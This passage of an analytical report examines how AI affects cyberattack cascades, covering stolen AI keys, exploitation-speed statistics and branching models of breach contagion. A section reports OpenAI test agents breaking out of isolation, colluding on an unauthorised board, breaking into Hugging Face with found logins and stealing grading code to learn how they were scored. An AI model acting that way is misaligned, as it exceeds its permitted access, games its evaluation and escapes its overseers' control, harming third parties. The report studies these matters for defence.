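The best evidence of AI at this step is still Anthropic's 2025 case, in which Claude helped set the ransoms and write the notes. Later reports describe profitable attacks but give less detail on whether AI helped collect the money. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a money-seeking group that used ARTEX against financial firms in October. The FBI mentions thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal details of about 67,000 people. In both cases the attackers used ARTEX to get in, which doesn't show whether they used AI to profit from the data afterwards.

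React2Keys took keys to cryptocurrency exchanges and payment services, which a thief can use to move money without having to sell the keys. Extortion is harder to automate because someone has to convince the victim, negotiate and collect. A model can write the messages, but the criminal still needs a way to receive the money without getting caught. If attackers can break in faster than they can make money from the access, they will accumulate access they have no time to use. They may then sell it, and buyers would start more of the follow-on breaches.

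### Paying for the next attack with stolen AI

Running AI agents costs money, and AI companies ban customers they catch hacking. A thief using a stolen AI account avoids both problems, and switches to another stolen account if the provider blocks it.

React2Keys did this on a large scale. The attacker tested stolen AI keys with about ten providers and used victims' Claude Code logins to run AI on their subscriptions. If a stolen Amazon account had no access to Anthropic's models, a script used the stolen credentials to apply for access. The attacker also used stolen cloud accounts to search for more vulnerable servers. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, reports that victims paid for most of the campaign.

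Attackers now routinely steal keys to AI services as well. Talos found keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers in the data that the scripts had collected. Companies often keep such keys together in a gateway to AI services, such as LiteLLM. In August Microsoft (2026) described a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway and, separately, an intrusion into RAGFlow, a program that lets AI models search a company's documents. The RAGFlow intruders tried to intercept credentials for AI providers as staff added them, so a company that replaced a stolen key could lose the new one too if the intruders still had access.

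Attackers also steal the computing power to run models. Google described an attacker who, in April 2026, used an exposed GitHub token to start powerful GPU machines at the victim's expense. A group with suspected links to China appears to have installed freely downloadable models inside the cloud accounts of organisations it had broken into, where no AI company could see its prompts. Air and colleagues expected a self-copying AI worm's main obstacle to be finding servers with a big enough GPU. An attacker with the right cloud credential can rent one in the victim's name, so that obstacle may be lower than their experiment suggests.

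Stolen AI access does not give attackers a way into the next victim's systems. The attackers in these cases could have bought the same service or rented the same machines, so by the test of dependence used here, a breach carried out with stolen AI access is not a follow-on breach for that reason alone. The stolen access still adds to the harm because attackers who pay nothing for each attempt can make more of them, including on credentials too unpromising to justify paying for an agent. Victims can end the access once they notice the bill, which is easier for a small firm with a steady monthly charge than for a large one whose AI spending fluctuates.

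### Agents that no criminal directed

In July 2026 AI agents carried out several of these steps against a real company without being told to. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and used logins they had found. In August the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieve private grading code.

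In the criminal cases, a person supplied at least the aim and usually the target. In this case, the aim came from an ordinary test, and the agents themselves chose an outside company's systems as a way to achieve it. They also shared what they found, so one agent could start where another had finished. Human criminals mostly do this by selling each other access and lists of passwords, which takes time and some trust.

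The case shows that a cascade could begin without a criminal, when an agent goes too far in pursuing a test or an office task. It does not show what criminals can do now, because a leading laboratory supplied the models and the computing power for more than a thousand agents. The agents also had no use for money, so nobody learned whether they could have made any from their access.

### Scripts with AI attached?

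Much of this evidence is also consistent with criminals running the same attacks as before and using AI mainly to write and supervise their scripts. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that tools such as ARTEX change neither the techniques attackers use nor the flaws they target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre titled its alert "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster". Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used the tool to speed up work they were already doing. According to Paubox, an email-security company, Verizon's 2026 report found that fewer than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted attackers involved techniques with one known precedent or none. Security firms also have a commercial reason to put AI in their headlines, and Google and Microsoft sell both AI and protection against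 it.

AI can still matter a great deal to cascades without new techniques, because a cascade only needs somebody to use what the last victim lost. In the past, much of the loot went unused. LinkedIn's stolen passwords worked for years, and the tokens taken from Cloudflare apparently weren't used to break into anything. One likely reason is that thieves had more loot than people to work through it. If so, agents that repeat familiar tricks with little human effort could raise the number of follow-on breaches more than a brilliant new exploit would. CISA's alert supports this. It says the tools increase both the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes tried, and that CISA has responded to numerous such incidents in the United States, at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

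The most useful disagreement between the sceptics and their opponents is about what happens when an attack hits something unexpected. A script stops, or repeats the same failed step, unless its author foresaw the problem. The attack on the internet provider continued through a series of failures, with a sensible change after each one. A skilled person could have made those changes, and Microsoft cannot rule out that one did. The six-hour harvest is stronger evidence that AI agents can adapt on their own, because Google's investigators found that the troubleshooting ran without an operator. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes recent intrusions with such tools as highly automated, which leaves room for some human direction.

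The AI company whose model the attackers used can best tell what the AI did and what people did, because it can read the prompts. Anthropic could therefore put a figure on Claude's share of the work in its reports, while Microsoft, looking at a victim's servers, could not. Outsiders can't check that figure, and some security researchers doubted the November 2025 report because Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others look for the same attackers. This kind of evidence may also become scarcer, because attackers who run downloadable models on stolen machines leave no prompts with any AI company, and those who use stolen accounts are harder to tell from the accounts' real owners.

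A better test would track how the stolen credentials were used, much as Google's researchers did with leaked passwords. Researchers could ask the companies that issued the 50,000 credentials from React2Keys how many the attacker used, how soon, and against whom. The same information for the 766 servers that Talos studied would provide a comparison. If AI is helping attackers do more with stolen credentials, those stolen in November should have led to more follow-on breaches per credential than those the scripts collected.

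## Has AI shortened the time between a breach and its exploitation?

Attackers have become faster by several measures since 2018, and AI is often credited. The figures cited as evidence measure three different intervals. Time to exploit runs from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw. Hand-off time runs from when one criminal group gets into a network to when a second group has access to it. Time to first abuse runs from the leak of a credential to the first attempt to use it. Time to first abuse is the most relevant to cascades, but the other two get more press coverage because security firms publish yearly figures for them.

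### Time to exploit

The best-known series of figures comes from Mandiant and its parent company, Google. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a personal web page, collects these figures, grouped by when the flaws became public.

| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

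The page calls these figures medians, but Google reports them as means, which a few extreme cases can change a lot.

The average time from patch to first known attack can fall below zero because some attacks come before the patch. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. If the first known attack came ten days before the patch, the flaw counts as −10. Flaws that attackers first exploit after the patch, known as n-days, count as positive numbers.

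The series covers only flaws that attackers have exploited and for which Mandiant has a reasonably reliable date. For 2023, it included 138 flaws, of which 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The average excludes the great majority of published flaws because they are not known to have been exploited.

The average therefore depends on the mix of zero-days and n-days as well as on how fast attackers work. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, six 20 days before the patch and four 40 days after it. The average is 4 days. If the next year's ten flaws include seven zero-days and three n-days, with the same head starts and delays, the average drops by six days to −2, although no attacker worked faster. A similar shift happened in 2023, when the share of zero-days rose to 70% from 61% or 62% in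 earlier years, as CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* (2024) reports.

Attackers also exploited n-days sooner, so the mix doesn't explain the whole fall. In 2023 they exploited 12% of them within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Only two took longer than six months, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years.

Some of the change may have nothing to do with attackers. If a software maker takes longer to patch a flaw already under attack, the average falls. It also falls when investigators get better at finding early attacks, because an earlier first known attack pushes the average further below zero. CPO Magazine suggests that better detection accounts for part of the 2023 change. The newest figure is also likely to rise, since an estimate made before late 2026 cannot include flaws that became public in late 2025 but were first attacked in late 2026.

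Most of the fall came too early for AI agents to have caused it. The average dropped by 70 days in all, 58 of them by 2023. The largest single drop, from 32 days to 5, came that year, when chatbots were still new. The earliest attacks that Anthropic has described as carried out largely by an agent date from 2025, so agents could explain only the last six days of the fall, from −1 to −7.

Mandiant doesn't attribute even those six days to AI. Kutscher (2026), announcing the −7 figure for Mandiant's consulting business in *M-Trends 2026*, wrote that 2025 was not the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Analytics Drift nevertheless describes the change as the "AI exploit window going negative".

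Charrier and colleagues, who also work for Google, offer a different cause. Chinese espionage groups used to guard their exploits closely, but more of them now attack the same flaw soon after it becomes public, which suggests that they write exploits faster and share them. Their yearly counts of zero-days show no surge either, with 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. They discuss AI speeding up exploit development only as a forecast for 2026.

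### Other ways of measuring the same thing

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, measures the time from a flaw's public entry in CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws, to the first evidence of an attack. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers had exploited 23.6% of the flaws in VulnCheck's 2024 data, and 28.96% of those in its 2025 data, on or before the day of the entry. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the share fell back to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. The median time still fell, from 120 days to 80.

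These two changes are consistent if the slower attacks are the ones that sped up. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in the two years before, although the number of published flaws had jumped by 45% in six months. So the median seems to have fallen because attackers took less time to exploit flaws they didn't reach in the first month. If AI had turned every new flaw into an attack within hours, there would have been many more exploits in the first days.

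VulnCheck and Mandiant count different flaws, so VulnCheck's median of 80 days and Mandiant's mean of −7 days need not conflict. VulnCheck includes old flaws whose first known attack came only this year, and a third of its recent entries concern website-building software such as WordPress and its add-ons. Mandiant covers flaws that became public in a given year and counts days from the release of the patch.

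Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers discovered with the help of AI. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Attackers may still exploit some of the others, since attacks often begin months or years after a flaw becomes public.

The most dramatic numbers come from the website Zero Day Clock, which shows the time to exploit a flaw shrinking from 2.3 years to 1.6 days over eight years and forecasts one minute in 2028. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) criticizes the chart. The site defines its measure inconsistently, as the time until an attack in one place and the time until an exploit is available in another. Hardly anyone kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018, so the early data is thin. The site also relies on CVE dates, and a CVE entry can appear long after a flaw becomes public. If attackers exploit the flaw in between,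 it looks like a zero-day even though it was already public. This may be why Zero Day Clock lists 320 zero-days for 2024 while the blogger's own database lists 89. The blogger works on that database, which competes with the site's sources, but Google's independent count was similar, at 78.

The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. The median depends partly on how quickly CISA adds flaws to the list. The list gives the date each flaw was added, and jericho.blog criticises it for omitting the date of the first attack.

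| Source | Counting starts | Counting stops | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Mandiant | Patch released | First known attack | Mean from 63 days (2018–19) to −7 (2025, estimate) |
| VulnCheck | CVE entry published | First evidence of attack | Median from 120 days (2025) to 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Flaw published | Entry on CISA's list | Median from 8.5 days to 5.0 |
| Zero Day Clock | CVE entry published | Attack or available exploit | 2.3 years to 1.6 days over eight years |

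All four measures fell, which is good evidence that exploitation has sped up, but none of them separates attackers who used AI from those who did not.

### How fast a model can turn a patch into an attack

A patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, but turning that clue into a usable exploit takes skill. Although jericho.blog is sceptical about the chart, it suggests AI could be the "game changer" here because some of the most potent exploits used to take weeks to write.

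In April 2026, according to xm4ch1ne, Anthropic described controlled tests in which its model Claude Mythos Preview turned a published flaw into a working exploit in hours without human help. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm could also attack newly published flaws, though it ran on a much weaker model. By November, Google had found criminals using agents that watched for new patches and attacked the flaws they fixed.

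How much AI shortens the average time to exploitation depends on what was slowing attackers down. If it was writing the exploit, attacks should start sooner whenever ready-made exploit code is available. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, an older Cyentia study, found that attacks began 98 days earlier on average when someone released exploit code before the patch. Part of that difference may arise because an attractive flaw draws researchers and criminals at the same time. Mandiant's analysis of 2023 found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the start of attacks.

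Two of Mandiant's examples suggest why. Attackers quickly began using an exploit for a simple flaw in a WordPress payments add-on, and could run it automatically against many sites. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's firewalls, despite immediate publicity and public exploits, because making an attack work reliably against a well-protected device was hard. A model that could do this engineering would therefore save attackers the most time on difficult flaws in valuable equipment. It would change little where attackers already had a working exploit or saw nothing worth stealing.

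An attacker who learns of a flaw from its patch can't exploit it before the patch exists, so even if AI wrote exploits instantly, the time to exploitation in those cases could fall only to zero. In the example of ten flaws above, that would lower the second year's average from −2 to −14, because the three n-days would no longer offset the seven zero-days. After that, AI could lower the average further only by helping attackers find flaws before the makers fix them.

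Google reported the first such case in May 2026. Criminals were planning a mass attack with a zero-day exploit that Google believes they developed with AI, because the code had the tidy, textbook layout typical of a model's output and included a made-up severity score. Google alerted the software's maker and may have prevented the attack. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second login step on a popular administration tool. Exploits of this type are especially relevant to cascades because they would make stolen passwords work on accounts protected by a second step. The 23andMe attacker got into none of the accounts with that protection.

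The claim that AI caused the fall in time to exploit up to 2025 is unsupported, but it is plausible that AI is shortening the interval now, since the cases from May and November show that real attackers have the means. VulnCheck's figures stop in June, before ARTEX appeared, so they can't show how agents affected the averages in the second half of the year.

### Verizon's "months to mere hours"

Verizon makes the boldest claim about AI and speed in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for its yearly report. It announced that attackers were using AI to exploit known flaws faster, "shrinking the window for defense from months to mere hours". News sites repeated the phrase, but the press release gives no measurement to support it, such as the median time to exploitation before AI and now. Verizon also notes that its data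 is from 2025 and so predates the latest models.

The report's evidence on AI comes from a collaboration with Anthropic. jcmunera (2026), a blogger, describes it as a study of 793 people or groups whom Anthropic had penalised for misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. The researchers sorted the attackers' requests using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The median attacker asked for help with about 15 techniques, and the most active with 40 or 50. Anthropic (2026) later published its own longer analysis, which covers 832 banned accounts and one more month.

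The data shows that attackers asked Claude for help with a wide range of tasks, nearly all of them familiar. It covers only people whom one company caught, and it does not link their requests to patch dates or attack dates, so nobody could use it to calculate a time to exploit. Verizon's phrase "months to mere hours" may describe what some attackers can now do, but Verizon's published evidence does not show that AI made the typical attack that much faster.

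### Hand-offs between criminal groups

In intrusions Mandiant investigated where one group got in and another took over, the median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) also reports that such intrusions made up 9% of the firm's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

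Twenty-two seconds is too short for one person to sell access to another, but the two groups have often made their deal before they choose a victim. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) explains that the first group used to break in and then look for a buyer on a criminal forum. Now it often works directly with a partner and installs the partner's preferred malware during the original infection. The 22 seconds therefore mostly measure the time one program takes to fetch and start another, and aren't evidence that software agents now negotiate the sales.

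This does not require AI, and Mandiant's explanation does not mention it. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the interval has fallen steadily since 2023, which fits a gradual change in business arrangements. Criminals may use models to write some of the malware involved, but that would not explain why the sale has disappeared. The faster hand-off is well documented, at least among Mandiant's clients, but the claim that AI caused it is unsupported.

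The 22-second figure is also a poor measure of how soon a victim suffers serious harm, because the second group can start work whenever it likes once the malware is in place. In one 2025 case, the first infection came through malware disguised as a browser update, and the first sign of a person from the second group at work on the network appeared about 70 minutes later. That group then destroyed the victim's backups and deployed ransomware. Seventy minutes is a more useful guide for defenders than 22 seconds, although it comes from a single case.

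A hand-off, like the extortion partnerships described earlier, makes a breach worse without adding a victim to the cascade. Ransomware gangs benefit most. Attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30% of the ransomware cases Mandiant handled in 2025, up from 15% in 2024. A cascade could speed up similarly if thieves had a partner ready to use credentials stolen from one company to attack the next, but Mandiant's figures do not cover that kind of hand-off.

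### From leaked credential to first abuse

Researchers can measure time to first abuse by planting a working key where thieves are likely to look and waiting for somebody to use it. In a test Unit 42 published in 2023, attackers found Amazon keys researchers had left in public GitHub folders and began using them within about five minutes. Attackers could find such keys with simple programs that watch GitHub for new files and pick out text in the format of a key.

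Attackers were already exploiting publicly exposed keys within minutes before AI agents were capable of much. An agent might cut five minutes to one, but few owners would notice the leak and revoke the key in those four minutes. There is no good evidence that AI has made a difference for these keys, and there is little room for it to make one.

Credentials that a thief keeps private don't follow this pattern. In the cases described earlier, the delay before someone used them ranged from less than a day to probably three years. If the long delays happen because thieves have more stolen data than people to work through it, AI agents could shorten them.

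Agents also use exposed credentials they find while doing another task. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found publicly exposed logins for four accounts at four different services along the way. They used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. The accounts' owners had no connection to Hugging Face or the test. A human intruder could have done the same, but only if they thought the search was worth their time.

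AI plausibly shortens the time thieves take to use privately held credentials, but nobody has measured this. Researchers could help by planting keys inside a decoy company's files, where a thief would have to break in and read them, instead of on a public page. Repeating the test each year would show whether the typical delay was falling from weeks to hours.

### How long defenders take

How much attackers' speed matters depends on how long a break-in stays hidden and how long a stolen credential keeps working. Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is in a network before being detected. The median in Mandiant's cases fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

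The recent rise in dwell time probably reflects a change in the kinds of intruder Mandiant saw. Spies and the North Koreans who take remote jobs under false names both try to stay hidden, and the median for each group was 122 days. Ransomware gangs announce themselves, which keeps their dwell times short. Mandiant's clients detected 52% of the intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% the year before, and those that did took about nine days. When an outsider had to tell them, the median was 25 days, up from 11.

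The first malicious release of LiteLLM came less than five days after the one at Trivy. An intruder with the typical dwell time of 14 days could take two more steps of that length before the first victim noticed anything. A dwell time this long also makes some of AI's speed redundant, because an agent that gathers credentials in six hours instead of six days gains little if the victim takes two weeks to notice either way. Speed helps more against a company that watches its network closely, where an intrusion that spreads to more servers in 13 minutes may be over before anyone reads the first alert.

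Very long intrusions also make it hard to trace where a chain of attacks began. Mandiant found that intrusions involving one stealthy back door, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. By the time someone finds the intruder, the logs showing how they got in are gone, along with any evidence that they used something stolen from another victim.

Patching has also become slower. The median time for a full fix in Verizon's data rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, as SecurityWeek (2026) reports, and the share of flaws on CISA's list that organisations had fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. The 11-day rise in patching time is larger than the six-day fall in Mandiant's average time to exploit between 2024 and 2025. The two figures cover different flaws, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that slower patching widened the gap between exploitation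 and patching at least as much as faster attackers did.

Leaked secrets stay valid far longer than either of these intervals. GitGuardian retested secrets that were valid when it found them in 2022, and 64% still worked in January 2026. If owners had cancelled them at a constant rate, that would be about 12% a year, and it would take more than five years for half of them to stop working. Owners probably either cancel a secret soon after learning of the leak or never do, so the remaining ones could last even longer.

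Owners presumably never noticed most of the leaks behind the 64% figure. Companies that know of a theft do much better, as Salesloft and Trivy's developers did with the credentials they knew about. But a thief has years to use a credential that nobody knows was stolen, with or without an AI agent.

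## When does one breach lead to many more?

A stolen credential leads to another breach only if a thief uses it before its owner cancels it. R is the average number of follow-on breaches that each breach directly causes in this way. Cascades die out on their own if R is below 1, but some keep growing if it is above 1.

### The average size of a cascade

A seed breach causes R follow-on breaches on average. Each of those causes R more, so the next generation has R × R, or R², and the one after that has R³. The average number of victims in the whole cascade, including the seed, is

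1 + R + R² + R³ + …

If R is below 1, each term is smaller than the one before and the sum settles at a finite number, S. Everything after the first term is R times the whole series, so S = 1 + R × S, which rearranges to

S = 1/(1 − R)

An R of 0.5 gives an average cascade of two victims, 0.9 gives ten and 0.99 gives a hundred. The same increase in R does more harm the closer R is to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a victim to the average, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five.

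If R is 1 or more, the terms never shrink and the average has no limit. A real cascade would then grow until something outside the formula stopped it, such as a shortage of victims.

### Why sizes vary so much

When R is near 1, the average is a poor guide to a typical cascade. The table shows the results if each breach has many small, independent chances of leading to another, so that the number of follow-on breaches varies randomly around R (a Poisson distribution).

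| R | Average victims | Cascades that end with the seed | Cascades with 100 or more victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | Almost none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7% |

When R is 0.9, more than half of all cascades have only one or two victims. The 1.7% that reach 100 victims contain about a third of all victims. The standard deviation, which measures how far sizes typically stray from the average, is 30, or three times the average. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, equals R/(1 − R)³, so it grows much faster than the average as R approaches 1.

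Luck early in the cascade causes this spread. A seed that happens to cause five follow-on breaches instead of one gives the cascade a head start. If R is 0.5, that head start halves with each generation and soon disappears, but if R is 0.9, it shrinks by only a tenth each generation.

Luck also matters when R is above 1. At an R of 1.2, about 69% of cascades still die out by chance, and the rest keep growing. Five cascades in a row would all die out about 15% of the time. Neither a short run of small cascades nor a single enormous one is good evidence of whether R is above or below 1.

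### A race between thief and owner

R depends on how quickly thieves use what they steal and how quickly owners cancel it. A simple formula combines the two:

R = m × v/(v + ρ)

Here m is the number of follow-on breaches that each breach would cause if thieves used every stolen credential before its owner revoked it. A theft of ten thousand passwords can have an m below 1 if hardly any of them open another organisation's systems. Thieves use a given credential at rate v, and owners revoke it at rate ρ. If thieves take ten days on average to use a credential, v is 0.1 per day.

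The formula assumes exponential waiting times, meaning that the chance of use or revocation on any given day stays the same however much time has already passed. In any short interval, the chance of use is proportional to v and the chance of revocation to ρ, so use comes first in a share v/(v + ρ) of cases.

The values of m in this table are illustrative because nobody has measured m. The last column gives R for a higher m, followed by the average number of victims where that average exists.

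| Average time to use | Average time to revocation | Used in time | R if m = 0.9 | Average victims | R if m = 1.2 (average victims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 days | 33% | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.40 (1.7) |
| 1 day | 5 days | 83% | 0.75 | 4.0 | 1.00 (no limit) |
| 1 hour | 5 days | 99% | 0.89 | 9.3 | 1.19 (no limit) |
| 1 minute | 5 days | Over 99.9% | 0.90 | 10.0 | 1.20 (no limit) |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.60 (2.5) |

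If thieves cut their time from ten days to an hour, R triples. Cutting it again, from an hour to a minute, raises R by less than 1%, because at an hour they already beat the owners 99 times in 100. Only the ratio between the two times matters, so if thieves and owners both become ten times faster, R stays the same.

R can never exceed m, so if m is 0.9, a runaway cascade can't happen however fast attackers are. If m is above 1, R passes 1 once attackers are more than 1/(m − 1) times as fast as owners, which is five times as fast when m is 1.2. Attackers who already use credentials within minutes can therefore make cascades larger only by raising m, for example by finding uses for stolen material they used to ignore.

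How quickly thieves use stolen credentials still affects how fast a growing cascade spreads. If m is 1.2 and credentials are revoked after five days, the number of victims doubles about every 3.6 hours when thieves take an hour to use each credential, which gives people time to respond. When thieves take a minute, the number doubles about every three and a half minutes, too fast for people to respond.

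The assumption about waiting times is least realistic for revocation. GitGuardian found that 64% of the leaked secrets it retested still worked after about four years, which suggests that owners cancel a credential soon or never. Suppose they cancel half after an hour on average and never cancel the rest. With m at 0.9, a thief who takes ten days still uses slightly more than half of the credentials, and R is 0.45. A thief who takes an hour uses three-quarters, and R is 0.68. The slow thief loses much less than in the table because half of the credentials are never canceled.

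### Estimating R from breach records

When the total number of breaches is steady, R equals the share that are follow-ons, the rule applied earlier to Google Cloud's figures. This follows from the formula for cascade size: an average cascade has 1/(1 − R) victims, and one of them is the seed, so seeds make up a share 1 − R of all breaches and follow-ons make up the remaining R.

Epidemiologists use the same method for diseases that keep arriving from abroad, treating imported cases as the seeds. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* reports that 21% of the country's measles cases from 2014 to 2016 were imported, which gives an R of 0.79. A separate estimate from outbreak sizes gave 0.83. The agreement is encouraging, but the method is harder to apply to breaches, because health officials can ask patients about recent travel, whereas a company often doesn't know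 where an intruder got its password.

Verizon has the largest set of breaches for estimating R, the average number of later breaches that each breach causes. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that attackers first got in through credential abuse in 13% of breaches, excluding staff errors and insider misuse. If all of those breaches, and no others, followed from earlier breaches, R would be 0.13 and the average cascade would have 1.15 victims, including the first.

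That could be too high, because some of the credentials came from the victims themselves. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* lists phishing and infostealers as sources alongside data from previous breaches.

There are more reasons to think the 13% figure is too low. Descope explains that Verizon began counting pretexting, in which an attacker uses a false story to talk a victim into giving access, as a separate way in. This moved some breaches out of credential abuse, which would have accounted for 16% under the old method. The 13% also leaves out poisoned software updates and fraudulent messages that draw on stolen records. Wider categories capture more of these, but they also include many breaches that don't belong.

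| Breaches counted as follow-ons | Share, and so R | Average victims per cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Credential abuse as the first step | 13% | 1.15 |
| The same, with the 2025 method | 16% | 1.19 |
| Credential abuse at any stage | 39% | 1.6 |
| Any third-party involvement | 48% | 1.9 |

The last row is certainly too broad because, as Descope notes, it includes flaws in other companies' software, which attackers can exploit without having stolen anything. Its value is close to the upper limit of 0.45 that Google Cloud's figures gave for a different sample, but both have the same weakness, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate.

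Verizon's data gives a firmer upper limit on R. Few of the 31% of breaches that began with a software vulnerability can have depended on something taken from another victim. At most about 69% of breaches were therefore follow-ons, which would limit R to about 0.69 and the average cascade to about 3.2 victims. For R to reach 0.9, nine in ten breaches would have to result from earlier ones.

If the number of breaches is growing, these estimates need the same correction for growth per generation as Google Cloud's figures did, so the length of a generation matters. Verizon's ransomware data gives a rough idea of that length. Of the victims, 73% had an infostealer infection or credential leak in the year before the attack, and half of those had it within 95 days of the attack. If breaches doubled every year and a generation took 95 days, breaches would grow by a factor of 1.2 per generation, and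 the estimate of 0.13 would rise only to 0.16.

The 73% is not itself an estimate of R. Small organisations had a median of seven such leaks a year, and large ones about 20. If seven leaks fell at random through the year, 84% of dates would have one in the preceding 95 days, whether or not anyone used it. Many of the leaks also came from the victim's own computers.

Missing evidence pushes the estimate the other way. If investigators overlook a breach in the middle of a chain, the next breach looks like a seed, and one long cascade is counted as two short ones. *Downgrading disease transmission risk estimates using terminal importations* corrects for undetected cases by adding up the probabilities of all the outbreaks that could have produced the number of cases doctors saw. For example, five known cases could come from six with one missed, or from seven with two missed. Applying this correction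 to breaches would require the chance of detecting a breach, which nobody knows.

Seeds may also cause follow-on breaches at a different rate from the breaches that follow them. Creswell, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneity in the onwards transmission risk between local and imported cases*, found that estimates of R can be wrong when imported and local cases pass on a disease at different rates. Suppose each seed causes two follow-on breaches on average, because some seeds are break-ins at suppliers, but each follow-on causes only 0.1. The average cascade then has 3.2 victims, and 69% of breaches are follow-ons, which suggests an R of 0.69. Yet the cascade is nearly over after its first step. The Salesloft breach looked much like this. Whether such a cascade can keep growing depends on the 0.1, which can't be estimated from breach statistics that lump all follow-ons together.

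R, averaged over ordinary breaches, was probably well below 1 in the period covered. That period ended in October 2025, according to Verizon, so the data don't cover the agent-run campaigns of autumn 2026. They also leave out breaches that no one reported to the police forces, investigators or insurers that supplied the cases.

### Self-exciting models

Insurers have estimated contagion from the timing of attacks alone. If one attack makes others more likely, attacks will bunch together. The usual tool is a Hawkes process, a model from the early 1970s in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

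λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of attacks at time t, and μ is a steady background rate. The sum adds a boost for every earlier attack, where tᵢ is the time of that attack and φ gives the boost's size and how it fades. Adding up one attack's boost over all future time gives the branching ratio, the average number of further attacks that one attack directly triggers. It plays the same role as R. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026), which applies the model to failing companies, explains that a ratio above 1 produces a runaway process and a ratio below 1 a stable one.

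Baldwin, Gheyas and colleagues, in *Contagion in Cybersecurity Attacks*, used a related model to study reported threats to ten internet services from 2003 to 2011 and found strong evidence of contagion between them. For example, attacks on a common remote-login service predicted more attacks on other services. However, the data covered attack traffic, most of which probably never led to a breach. Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet (2020), in *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance*, fitted a Hawkes model to data breaches in the United States. The model fitted better when the added risk after a breach built up over time than when it was highest immediately. This would be expected if thieves need time to use what they stole, but delays in reporting could produce the same pattern.

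*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) provides the most informative fit. It calibrates its model on the 2,528 attacks listed for 2021 in Hackmageddon, a public list of significant attacks that Paolo Passeri selects by his own judgement. The plain model gave a background rate of 2.7 attacks a day and a branching ratio of 0.61. With these values, the formula for cascade size gives 2.7 × 1/(1 − 0.61), or about 6.9 attacks a day, which matches the actual average.

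Attacks also bunch together when a new software flaw gives many attackers the same opportunity. The researchers therefore let each newly published flaw raise the attack rate too, and tried three lists of flaws. The branching ratio fell to 0.58 with the flaws that Hackmageddon linked to attacks, and to 0.56 with CISA's list of exploited flaws. It fell to 0.36 with a national database of published flaws, which included nearly 18,000 serious enough to count for 2021 and fitted the data best. With that database, the average cascade shrank from about 2.6 attacks to 1.6, which suggests that nearly half of the apparent contagion had come from leaving out the flaws.

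The error can be even larger. In a simulation with a true ratio of 0.71, the plain model, which leaves out outside events, gave an estimate of 1.04, which would have meant a runaway process. The model that included outside events gave 0.69. More recent parameters in *Multivariate Self-Exciting Processes with Dependencies (MSPD)* (Hillairet, 2026) imply a ratio of about 0.35, close to the lower of the earlier results.

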